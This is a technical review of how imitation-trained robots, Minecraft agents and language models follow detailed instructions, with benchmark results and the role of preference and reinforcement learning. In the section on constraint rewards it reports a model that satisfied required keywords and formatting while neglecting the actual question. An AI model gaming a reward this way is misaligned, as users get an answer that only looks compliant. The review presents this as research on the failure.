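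Of these studies, RoboFollow comes closest to showing an agent that gets the gist and misses the details, but prohibitions and numbers are hard to judge from it. The last row of the table combines order, "not" and "if … then", so it doesn't show how often the robot obeyed a prohibition. RoboFollow also has no family of tasks about numbers, such as "two cows".

Lian and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real robot after it had learned from demonstrations with one block. The task was to put all the blocks in a box. The robot succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts with one block, 19 with two and 13 with three. If each block independently had the one-block success rate, the robot would succeed about 21 times with two blocks and 17 with three. Most of the decline therefore comes from having more blocks to move, and is little evidence of whether the robot understood "all".

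### More than one instruction for the same scene

The bound suggests fixing this by collecting recordings in which different instructions lead to different actions in the same scene. CAST, a method by Glossop and colleagues, adds *counterfactual labels* to existing datasets, pairing recorded scenes with alternative instructions and matching actions. The actions have to change along with the instructions, because relabelling a recording of someone fetching a cow as "fetch the sheep" would teach the policy to fetch a cow when asked for a sheep.

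Fang and colleagues tested the effect of extra demonstrations on a real robot. Each scene had one main task with 20 demonstrations and two alternatives with zero, one or two demonstrations each. The success counts below combine four alternative tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | H(ℓ \| v) in nats | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 8 |
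| 2 | 0.57 | 22 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative task greatly improved performance, but they also taught the robot how to do those tasks, so better use of the instruction may explain only part of the gain.

RoboFollow shows the limit of this remedy. Its training scenes have up to 16 tasks each, but the policies still did badly with new combinations. A network can fit such a dataset by treating each sentence as the name of a task, without learning what "left" or "not" means. Doubling the demonstrations to 50 per task improved π0.5's choices in every test but left the gap between trained instructions and new combinations at about 55 points. Training with five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised its score from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the layout and the combination were new, but had almost no effect on new combinations in familiar layouts. Guo and colleagues didn't test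 whether more varied layouts in training would help.

Instructions for a pen-building agent would have to vary each qualifier separately. Recordings of "two cows", "three cows" and "two sheep" in the same village would make both the number and the animal matter. Some combinations could be held out to test whether the agent had learned the individual words or only whole instructions.

### Amplifying the instruction

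Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of the words without collecting more data. Their method computes the robot's movement twice, with the instruction and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the robot would move 10 cm left without the instruction and 8 cm left with it. With ω = 1.5, it moves 7 cm left. The instruction now has more influence, but the robot still goes left, so the method needs a reasonably strong signal from the instruction to begin with.

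On LIBERO-CF, the best version, which uses a second model trained without instructions, raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. On the real robot, it raised the combined successes in the table above from 3, 8 and 22 to 8, 20 and 30, so it worked well together with extra demonstrations.

Other tests were less favourable. Guo and colleagues found that similar guidance made π0.5 worse even on instructions from training, perhaps because the model's prediction without an instruction is close to a random guess when a scene has 16 possible tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that guidance reduced reaches for a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, because amplifying the word "soup" also strengthened the tendency to reach for the can's old location.

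Their method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. In the LIBERO-PRO set where π0.5 had struggled most with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which π0.5 apparently couldn't locate by name.

### Learning what is possible before what to do

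Another group of methods splits the policy in two:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

The first term, the *vision prior*, gives the probability of each action in this scene when the instruction is unknown. The second, the *language term*, measures how well the instruction fits each action. Xu, Zhu and colleagues introduced a version in 2025 that first learns to propose feasible actions from images alone, then learns to choose among them using the instruction.

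The split doesn't remove a bias in the data. If the vision prior favours the cow over the sheep by 99 to 1, the language term has to favour the sheep by more than 99 to 1 before the robot is more likely to fetch the sheep. But the split lets the developer train the language term separately, so it has a better chance of becoming that strong.

In a follow-up, *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first train the action part of the model on images without instructions, then add the instructions and train everything together. On a pick-and-place benchmark, this first stage raised the success rate with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%, and from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were unfamiliar too.

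Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, trains both parts at once. During training, it rewards the network when its summary of the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does. For a perfect model, the average reward is the mutual information I(a; ℓ | v), so the original bound limits it as well. Lian and colleagues accept that the fundamental solution is to collect more ambiguous scenes, and offer their method as a way to get more from existing data. LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, and from 71 to 97 of 120 attempts at picking up vegetables with a real robot.

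Xu and colleagues compared the methods on LIBERO-PRO. Averaged over its four task sets, the success rates were:

| | Objects moved | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

Robots trained with LangForce followed new instructions more often than π0.5 but did worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that the method makes the policy rely too much on the words. That would fit what Zhang and colleagues found about the direct route.

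APT seems to avoid the trade-off here, but other results are less clear. When Zhang and colleagues tested three of the four sets, π0.5 beat APT by 31.7% to 18.8% with moved objects, and the two were nearly equal with changed instructions (29.6% for π0.5 and 30.9% for APT). π0.5's 29.6% is far from the 1% that Xu and colleagues report, and we can't tell why from the published scores, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain. Guo and colleagues also found that LangForce did no better on RoboFollow than a similar model without it, and did worse on new combinations.

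A stronger vision-language model didn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues asked the vision-language model inside π0.5, after training, 20 questions about object identities, colours and positions, and it answered 3 correctly. A newer model answered 19 correctly, but a robot policy built on it still failed most tests with changed layouts or instructions. A model can evidently identify the block on the left without using that information to move the arm.

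### Pretraining on words and movements without images

Lin and colleagues first train the network without images. They cut existing demonstrations into short movements, such as lifting or rotating, and describe each in a phrase, which gives 33,000 examples without any new recordings. The network has to predict the movement from the phrase and the robot's joint positions, so it can't use the scene as a shortcut. It then trains on ordinary demonstrations with images.

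Pretraining on a mixture of examples with and without images raised success rates over no pretraining by 17.8 percentage points on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks, 3.4 points on LIBERO and 45 points on real tasks. Pretraining only on the examples without images also worked better than pretraining only on ordinary demonstrations.

These gains in overall success don't show how often the robot follows a qualifier, because it can also succeed more often by moving more skilfully. The method seems best suited to words that describe a movement, such as "upward" or "rotate". It can't teach the robot which of two cups is on the left, because without an image there are no cups to compare, and Lin and colleagues agree that choosing a target still requires vision.

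### Minecraft agents that take text or images as goals

Newer Minecraft agents accept a goal while they play, which BASALT's agents could not do. STEVE-1 is a version of VPT fine-tuned to follow short text instructions. The ROCKET agents receive an outline of the object to interact with, along with the type of interaction, such as "kill" or "use".

*ROCKET-1*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues, compares several agents on 12 tasks with 32 attempts each. Many of the tasks depend on location. In one, two fenced areas hold sheep, and the agent has to kill a sheep in the area on the right.

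| Agent | Form of the goal | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | None | 7% |
| GROOT-1 | Video | 9% |
| STEVE-1 | Text | 19% |
| ROCKET-1 | Outlines chosen with the help of a vision-language model | 82% |
| ROCKET-1 | Outlines chosen with the help of a person | 95% |

STEVE-1 reached 91% on one of the tasks with tools and 69% on one of the mining tasks, but 0% and 6% on the two hunting tasks. Its hunting failures can't all be due to missed qualifiers. If it reliably killed a sheep but ignored the word "right", it should succeed about half the time, assuming neither fence was easier to reach, so it probably often failed to kill any sheep. VPT, with no goal, did better on both hunting tasks, at 13% and 16%.

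ROCKET-1 has an obvious advantage because the object is found for it and kept marked in its view. Its training data also makes the goal informative. A program searches recordings of ordinary play for moments when the player hit or used something, then tracks that object back through the earlier frames and outlines it. The same view of a field can therefore appear with an outline around a cow in one recording and a sheep in another, and the outline shows where the player will go.

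Cai, Mu and colleagues (2026) describe its successor, ROCKET-2, in *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment*. A person marks the object only once, in a picture that can come from a different position, and the agent finds it from there. ROCKET-2 matched or beat ROCKET-1's best results on most of the tasks and ran three to six times faster. Cloning alone wasn't enough when the two viewpoints differed a lot, so the team also trained the network to predict where the marked object is in the agent's own view and whether it is visible.

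An outline can show exactly which cow to fetch, but it can't convey "only one kind of animal" or "don't harm the village", because neither condition refers to a single object on the screen. To build the pen with an agent that takes outlines as instructions, a person or a vision-language model would have to read the description, choose each target in turn, count the animals and notice if a sheep got in.

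## Language models fine-tuned on written demonstrations, and instructions with several conditions

A language model can read a rule that no outline on a screen could convey, such as "only one kind of animal". Developers usually train language models partly by cloning, too. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they collect good answers to a set of requests and train a pretrained model to predict them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT as closely related to behavioural cloning, because both learn from expert demonstrations without a reward.

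### Cloning with words as actions

A language model writes one token at a time. Its observation is the request x and whatever it has written so far, and its action is the next token. If a demonstrated answer has the tokens y₁ to y_T, the average loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same cloning loss as a language-conditioned robot policy, but without a camera view. A robot in a familiar kitchen can often predict the demonstrator's movements from the camera view, without using the instruction. A language model predicting the first sentence of an answer has little information besides the request, so SFT strongly encourages it to use the request's words.

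The qualifiers in an instruction help a model predict the demonstrated answer less than the main request does. "In two paragraphs" helps only if the training data also contains answers of other lengths to similar requests. Once an answer is under way, its text also shows its topic and style, so the model needs the instruction less to predict the rest, just as the later frames of a recording show which animal the player is fetching.

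Short memory matters much less here, because the model's input includes the request and everything it has written so far, up to a length limit. The model also doesn't have to infer a stated rule from what demonstrators avoided doing, though rules that nobody wrote down are as hard to learn as before.

Rare decisions still carry little weight in the training loss. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, asked GPT-4o to write a blog post about sleeping well, using exactly two bullet points, and it wrote at least four. In a 500-token demonstration, ending the list after the second bullet might depend on a single token. Raising that token's probability from 0.50 to 0.95 lowers the average loss per token by only 0.0013 nats.

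A model that writes its answer directly also can't go back and delete a mistake, though one that reasons in writing first can make a plan or a draft. Suppose a request forbids commas, and the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of writing one at each token. Only 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of its 500-token answers will contain no commas. To comply 99% of the time, it could write a comma no more than about once in 50,000 tokens.

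### InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI used SFT as the first of three stages in training InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the stages:

1. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
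2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts, about 33,000 in all. The team trained a reward model r on pairs of these answers with the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability.
3. The team trained the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The reward was the reward model's score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

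Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

These figures measure overall preference, not how often the models met a condition. The contractors also recorded whether each answer satisfied the explicit constraints in its prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT did so more often than GPT-3. The more relevant comparison is with the model trained only on demonstrations, and for that they provide charts but no percentages. InstructGPT was also trained on tens of thousands of extra prompts, so even a clear difference wouldn't show that training on rankings improves compliance with constraints more than the same number of additional demonstrations would.

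Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT still did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, but they didn't measure how much worse.

### A thousand examples, and then six more

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how far SFT could go without rankings or rewards by fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, the team wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks.

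Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

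Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. But they report in an appendix that their model, LIMA, was inconsistent when a request specified the structure of the answer, such as an article that had to include several named elements. After they added six examples with such requirements and retrained the model, its answers to a few test questions of this type improved greatly. It could now write a marketing plan with all the requested parts, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

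A few test questions are weak evidence, but the result fits the argument about qualifiers. If few training requests specify a structure, the model learns little about how those words should affect the structure of its answer. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect in conversation, where training on 30 example dialogues reduced LIMA's failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. By contrast, when they fine-tuned a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, the quality of its writing stayed about the same. Adding demonstrations of the missing behavior apparently helped more than adding many similar ones.

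As in Minecraft, the cloning loss was a poor guide to performance. LIMA's loss on unseen answers rose during training even as the answers it generated improved, so the researchers picked the final version by hand. Ouyang and colleagues likewise kept training after the loss on unseen demonstrations had begun to rise, because people's ratings of the model's answers were still improving.

Preference ratings can also be misleading. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. The specialised models were much more accurate on their own tasks. But on school maths problems, the LIMA-trained model won more of the pairwise comparisons, though many of its answers were wrong.

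### Copying ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on answers written by ChatGPT, so the demonstrator was a language model. They used a broad dataset, made up mostly of conversations that people had posted online, and another of about 6,000 short factual questions with answers.

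About 70 crowd workers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers then checked the models' accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

| | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17% | 20% |
| After the broad dataset | 10% | 15% |
| After the factual dataset | 22% | 27% |

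ChatGPT scored 31%. The broad imitation that had impressed the crowd workers made both models less accurate, but training on similar questions closed about two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT.

Imitation worked much better for style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The imitation models also copied the length and confident tone of ChatGPT's answers.

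The models that imitated ChatGPT learned its use of lists and the length of its answers well, and these are the kind of details that a fine condition specifies. Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation made the models far better at following instructions. These results don't fit the idea that cloned agents get the gist but miss the details. The models lacked correct content, probably because ChatGPT knew facts that they didn't. Training a model to reproduce answers it has no basis for teaches it to guess confidently.

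### Conditions that a program can check

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, checks responses with programs, which can count words reliably, rather than with crowd workers, who can miss factual errors. It has 25 types of constraint, each with its own short program. Its 541 prompts combine a task with up to three constraints, such as a minimum length or a ban on certain words.

Models soon did well on IFEval, which tests 25 types of instruction, and some with only two billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on these types, so they built IFBench, with 58 new types and 300 prompts. One of the new constraints is that the response must contain two statements for every question. Leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

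Tests like these can report both *instruction-level accuracy*, the share of all conditions that the model met, and *prompt-level accuracy*, the share of answers that met every condition.

A program can't check whether an explanation would suit a beginner or whether a summary is fair. For such conditions, an expert can write a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria for a grader to mark one by one, much as BASALT's judges answered six questions about each pen. InFoBench, an earlier benchmark, similarly splits each instruction into small requirements and uses a language model to mark them.

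Language models used as graders can be lenient. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers that a program had also checked. When the instructions had five constraints, GPT-4o passed 82% of the answers and the program passed 57%. With ten constraints, the figures were 66% and 21%. Expert criteria might reduce this problem by making each check more specific, but the results would still depend on how reliably the grader applies them.

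### Adding conditions to the same request

To isolate the effect of the number of conditions, Harada and colleagues took 216 writing tasks and gave each of them between one and ten constraints that didn't conflict. As in the earlier example with six conditions at 80% each, independent errors would make the chance of meeting all ten equal to the product of the separate chances. The table compares that prediction with the results for six of the models:

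| | One condition alone | Each condition among ten | All ten, predicted from the first column | All ten, predicted from the second | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
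| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 72% | 14% | 4% | 2% |

Accuracy fell much faster than the success rates for conditions given alone predict, but the success rates for conditions given ten at a time predict it well. Harada and colleagues calculated a separate rate for each type of constraint. Their prediction for ten conditions was off by 34 percentage points on average when they used rates from conditions given alone, and by 2 points when they used rates from conditions given ten at a time.

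Adding conditions makes each one harder to meet, but failing one is mostly unrelated to failing another, unlike with the animal pens. The constraints here were chosen to be compatible, and a model can miss the word count without affecting its bullet points.

How reliably a model follows a condition also depends on the type of condition. When given one constraint at a time, GPT-4o obeyed a ban on commas every time and avoided forbidden words in 95% of answers, but wrote the right number of sentences in only 73%. Prohibitions are hard to learn from recordings alone, but apparently not especially hard for a model to follow when the instructions state them.

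A second test by the same team measured the gist and the fine conditions separately. The models had to write a short Python program that worked (the gist) and obeyed up to six style rules (the fine conditions). As the number of rules increased, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly steady, but the share that both worked and followed every rule fell sharply.

The steepest drop may be mostly due to a conflict between two rules, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed all the rules in 96% of programs with one rule and in 1% with six. Most of the drop came from a limit of 79 characters per line, which it respected 97% of the time when that was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Another rule required a copy of the MIT License, a legal notice with long sentences. If the model pasted in the notice without adding line breaks, it would exceed the limit whenever the two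 rules appeared together. If every combination of rules was equally common, such a model could pass at most 93%, 80%, 60%, 33% and 0% of programs with two to six rules. Claude's actual scores were close to this, at 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1%, which suggests that this conflict explains most of the drop. GPT-4o still followed all six rules in 68% of programs.

Later work has tested many more conditions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a test of 20 models with 10 to 500 rules, each requiring a certain keyword. The strongest models' compliance held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), compliance also falls as the request or the answer gets longer and as a conversation goes on, and it depends on the order of the instructions.

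Harada and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current models perform. Most of these models had also trained on preferences or rewards after SFT, so the results don't measure what cloning alone can do. Extra reasoning seems to have helped. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning and goes through the constraints one at a time, met all ten of them twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini improved from 53% to 78% when set to reason for longer.

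### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same constraints

TÜLU 3, an open model with eight billion weights, comes closer to showing the effect of cloning, because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Pyatkin and colleagues tested these versions and then trained one of them further:

| | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| With preference training added | 81.1 | 25.5 |
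| With reinforcement learning added (final TÜLU 3) | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Preference-trained version, then reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

The cloned model (first row) met familiar kinds of constraint fairly often and new ones rarely. Each later stage improved both scores but also added training data, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the method.

For the last row, programs checked each constraint and set the reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training favoured the ones that scored higher than the others. This deals with two weaknesses of cloning. An extra bullet point takes up one token in 500, but the answer can lose its whole reward for that constraint. The model also learns from its own mistakes, which don't appear in the demonstrations.

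Pyatkin and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of reinforcement learning and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), though not of SFT. DPO raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one. They trained one copy of the same fine-tuned model with each method, using the same prompts and checks. The reinforcement learning model scored 85.8 on IFEval and the DPO model scored 76.9. On IFBench they scored 28.6 and 25.2, a gap that could be due to chance with only 300 prompts.

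*Instructions are all you need* (2025) compares SFT with other methods and reports that its own form of reinforcement learning gave the largest gains in following constraints for two models with seven billion weights. *RLSR* (2025) uses the same example answers as targets to copy in SFT and as the basis of a reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also did better in this paper, but on general benchmarks that don't check individual constraints.

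The studies have conflicting results on whether to start from demonstrations. In *RLSR*, SFT followed by reinforcement learning generally produced better written answers than reinforcement learning alone. Pyatkin and colleagues got their best IFBench scores without any SFT. They trained TÜLU 3's base model directly on constraints and reached 54.1, compared with 44.6 when the model went through SFT and preference training first. But the model without SFT could also reason at length before answering, which may explain the difference.

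They also disagree about whether training on some kinds of constraint helps with new ones. *VerIF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on five kinds also improved performance on most of the others in IFEval, and concludes that the skill generalises. Pyatkin and colleagues' model scored 92.2 on the kinds it had trained on but only 44.6 on new ones, up from 25.5. The two findings can both be right, because that model did improve on the new kinds, and IFEval is an easier test of generalisation since a model may have seen its constraints in earlier training.

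Cloning's poor record with combined conditions may come partly from demonstrations that seldom combine them. *Instruction Capacity* describes RECAST, a project that began from the observation that models start to fail when given more than about ten requirements, and that existing training sets contain no more than ten per example. Fine-tuning on examples with many more requirements made models better at following complex instructions. The six examples that helped LIMA also support this explanation.

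### When the constraint replaces the task

Rewarding a model for meeting constraints can also make it neglect the main task, which is the opposite of the error a cloned agent makes when it builds a pen but leaves out the gate. Pyatkin and colleagues asked their trained model how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required the answer to include certain words, highlighted sections and a minimum length. The model repeated the required words in bold without solving the problem.

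The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The team then added a reward model for overall answer quality. An answer that satisfied a constraint now received an extra point if its quality score passed a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell from 44.6 to 30, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared.

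## Adding human preferences and reinforcement learning to demonstrations

Unlike counting a language model's bullet points, checking from a Minecraft screen whether a pen holds two kinds of animal is too hard for a short program, but a person who has read the task description can do it. BASALT's judges made such checks after training, but developers can also train a reward model on these judgements and use it to improve the cloned agent, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

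Judges can also apply words that nobody has defined. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) uses the example "Put the ball close to the box". Putting the ball inside the box might technically bring it closest, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box. A judge can mark down an agent that puts the ball inside without defining "close" in centimetres.

### Why a verdict can carry a rare detail

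In the earlier example, removing stray animals took up about 0.03% of the recorded frames, so it hardly affected the cloning loss. But if a judge compares two pens that are otherwise equally good, a stray animal in one of them can decide the verdict.

The judge also sees the agent's mistakes instead of the players'. Suppose players leave a stray in 2% of their pens and the cloned agent does so in 30%. If a developer picks two of the agent's pens at random, exactly one contains a stray 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). For two of the players' pens, the figure is 4%. The more often the agent fails a condition, the more often the comparisons are about that condition.

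This works only if the agent usually builds a pen. If it finishes a pen in 10% of attempts, both videos show a finished pen in only 1% of pairs, and about one pair in 240 tests the rule about strays. In most of the other pairs, only one video or neither shows a finished pen.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives a general version of this argument. A judgement can't carry more information about behaviour than its entropy. If an agent succeeds half the time, a yes-or-no judgement carries up to one bit. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a judgement carries at most 0.011 bits, so it takes about 90 judgements to learn as much. The paper therefore recommends cloning human behaviour first and asking for judgements once the agent behaves sensibly.

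### From verdicts to a reward

The usual way to learn a reward from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores of two attempts into a probability that a judge prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward model's total score for attempt A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The training loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, as in InstructGPT. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every attempt's score does not change the loss.

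One round of the process might go like this for the pen:

1. The cloned agent makes two attempts in the same village. Both end with two cows behind a fence, but attempt B also has a sheep inside.
2. A judge who has read the description prefers A.
3. Say the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.6. It gives the judge's choice a probability of σ(−0.4), or 40%, for a loss of 0.91. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If they reach 2.4 and 0.4, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.
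4. The agent plays more attempts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. A penalty usually keeps the agent close to the cloned policy.
5. The judge compares some of the new attempts, and the process repeats from step 3.

The verdict records only that A was better, not why. Perhaps A also had a neater fence, or the sun was still up. The reward model needs enough pairs to learn that the sheep was the reason.

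### What happened in BASALT

At least three BASALT entries tried reward models, and none clearly gained from them.

NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, planned to combine demonstrations with human preferences but ran out of time to collect any. According to Shah and colleagues, the team generated the labels by rule instead:

- A clip of a person beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
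- A clip from late in an episode beats one from earlier.

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its reward produced no visible improvement. The team submitted the network it had trained by imitation instead of the reward-trained agent. The reward model therefore did not contribute to the team's pen score, which was the best of any team that year.

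The proposed explanation is that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but conveyed little about the task. The rules support this, since someone who had never read the description could apply all three. They never rank a pen with one kind of animal above a pen with two, and they rank a person's pen with a stray animal in it above anything the agent builds. A reward model might reach 80% just by recognising how people move the camera. According to the retrospective, real human judgements would probably work better, but this entry didn't test that.

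KAIROS, the team that had won in 2021 with a state machine, did use human judgements in 2022. People compared videos of its agent made during training, and a reward model built on VPT learned from their choices. The team combined this reward with IQ-Learn's imitation objective. It also added the ordinary cloning loss on the demonstrations and a penalty on large changes to the policy from one training iteration to the next. Another team, KABasalt, set out to train a reward model on preferences after a first phase of imitation. Milani and colleagues give these scores:

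| | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |

Both teams scored about the same as the baseline overall and somewhat worse on the pen task. Neither comparison isolates the effect of preferences, because both agents differed from the baseline in other ways.

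Engineering accounts for some of this. KABasalt's main contribution was getting VPT to work with existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning, and the team was still developing its method when the contest ended. According to Milani and colleagues, KAIROS followed the intent of the contest, which lowered its score. The rules didn't limit how much teams could script, and the winning team used scripting.

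The organisers also allowed only ten hours of human feedback, or two and a half hours per task if a team split it evenly. That is enough time to watch 15 pairs of full-length pen attempts at normal speed. A judge who watched ten-second clips and took ten seconds to decide on each pair could compare 300 pairs, but a ten-second clip seldom shows whether the whole pen is right. If only one pair in 240 tests the rule about strays, the reward model's training data would include about one example of it.

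### DeepMind's agents learn from people playing together

DeepMind's experiments had far more data. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, two people share a simulated room full of toys and furniture. One, the setter, types an instruction or a question, such as a request to lift an object beside a certain table. The other, the solver, carries it out or answers it. The team recorded 610,608 of these episodes, about two years of play, and cloned the solvers. The cloned agent was language-conditioned, meaning that it received the setter's words as input.

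Judges watched recordings of several versions and marked each attempt as a success or a failure:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 20% |
| With extra tasks that link words to images | 37% |
| With adversarial imitation as well | 47% |
| With practice on replayed human instructions as well | 57% |
| People | over 90% |

In one of the extra tasks, the network had to classify whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, so it had to use the words. The last version succeeded in 59% of attempts when people gave it instructions live.

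A smaller test in the same paper is one of the clearest examples of a cloned agent missing a detail. Every instruction was to put a named object on the bed, and the agent trained on 40,498 successful human episodes. Judging by its success rate, the plain clone chose the object at random. It had learned to put something on the bed, as every demonstration did, but not to use the object's name, which varied between demonstrations. Adding the extra tasks, adversarial imitation or both improved its performance without any human judgements of the agent's behaviour.

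In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), the team moved the play to a house with several rooms and recorded nearly three more years of it in five-minute episodes. The new agent still learned from demonstrations alone. It succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the human rate.

### Marking the moments that helped or hurt

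The same group added human feedback in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). Comparing two five-minute episodes with different rooms and instructions is hard, so the raters compared moments within one episode. They watched a recording and marked each point where the solver made progress or went wrong.

Their guidelines told raters which details to check. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", raters should mark an error if the solver picks up anything but an orange duck, wanders into another room or puts the duck somewhere other than the shelf. They should do the same if the solver knocks over other objects, which the instruction doesn't mention. That unstated rule is much like BASALT's ban on harming the village.

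The reward model assigns a value U to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If all the marks between two moments t₁ and t₂ are positive, the loss is

−log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

and if they are all negative, the two values swap places. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with two moments in place of two attempts. The agent's reward for each step is the change in U, so its rewards over an episode add up to U at the end minus U at the start. An agent that keeps picking up the duck and dropping it therefore gains nothing, provided that U falls as much after each drop as it rose before.

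The team also made artificial failures by pairing some recordings with instructions from other episodes, which forced the reward model to compare the behaviour with the instruction. Most of these swaps probably changed the whole task, though, so they would teach the model little about qualifiers such as colour.

The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of play. In some episodes, a second person took over when the agent failed and then handed control back, which produced corrections much like DAgger's. The team then trained the cloned agent with both the cloning loss and the learned reward. A program rebuilt recorded rooms and replayed the setters' instructions so the agent could practice.

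In live tests, the new agent succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the human rate. Abramson and colleagues report that the purely cloned agent's live success rate was significantly lower, but they show it only in a chart. An agent of nearly the same design succeeded over 70% of the time the previous year, which gives a rough idea of the cloned agent's rate.

The same gain would have been harder to get from more cloning. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and reinforcement learning then roughly doubled its success rate. The resulting agent also did better than a cloned agent more than twice its size.

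The improvement extended to instructions outside the training episodes. The learned reward rose about as much on held-out episodes as on training episodes. Judges also scored the agents on 162 scenarios that people had designed to be difficult, and the agent trained with feedback did significantly better.

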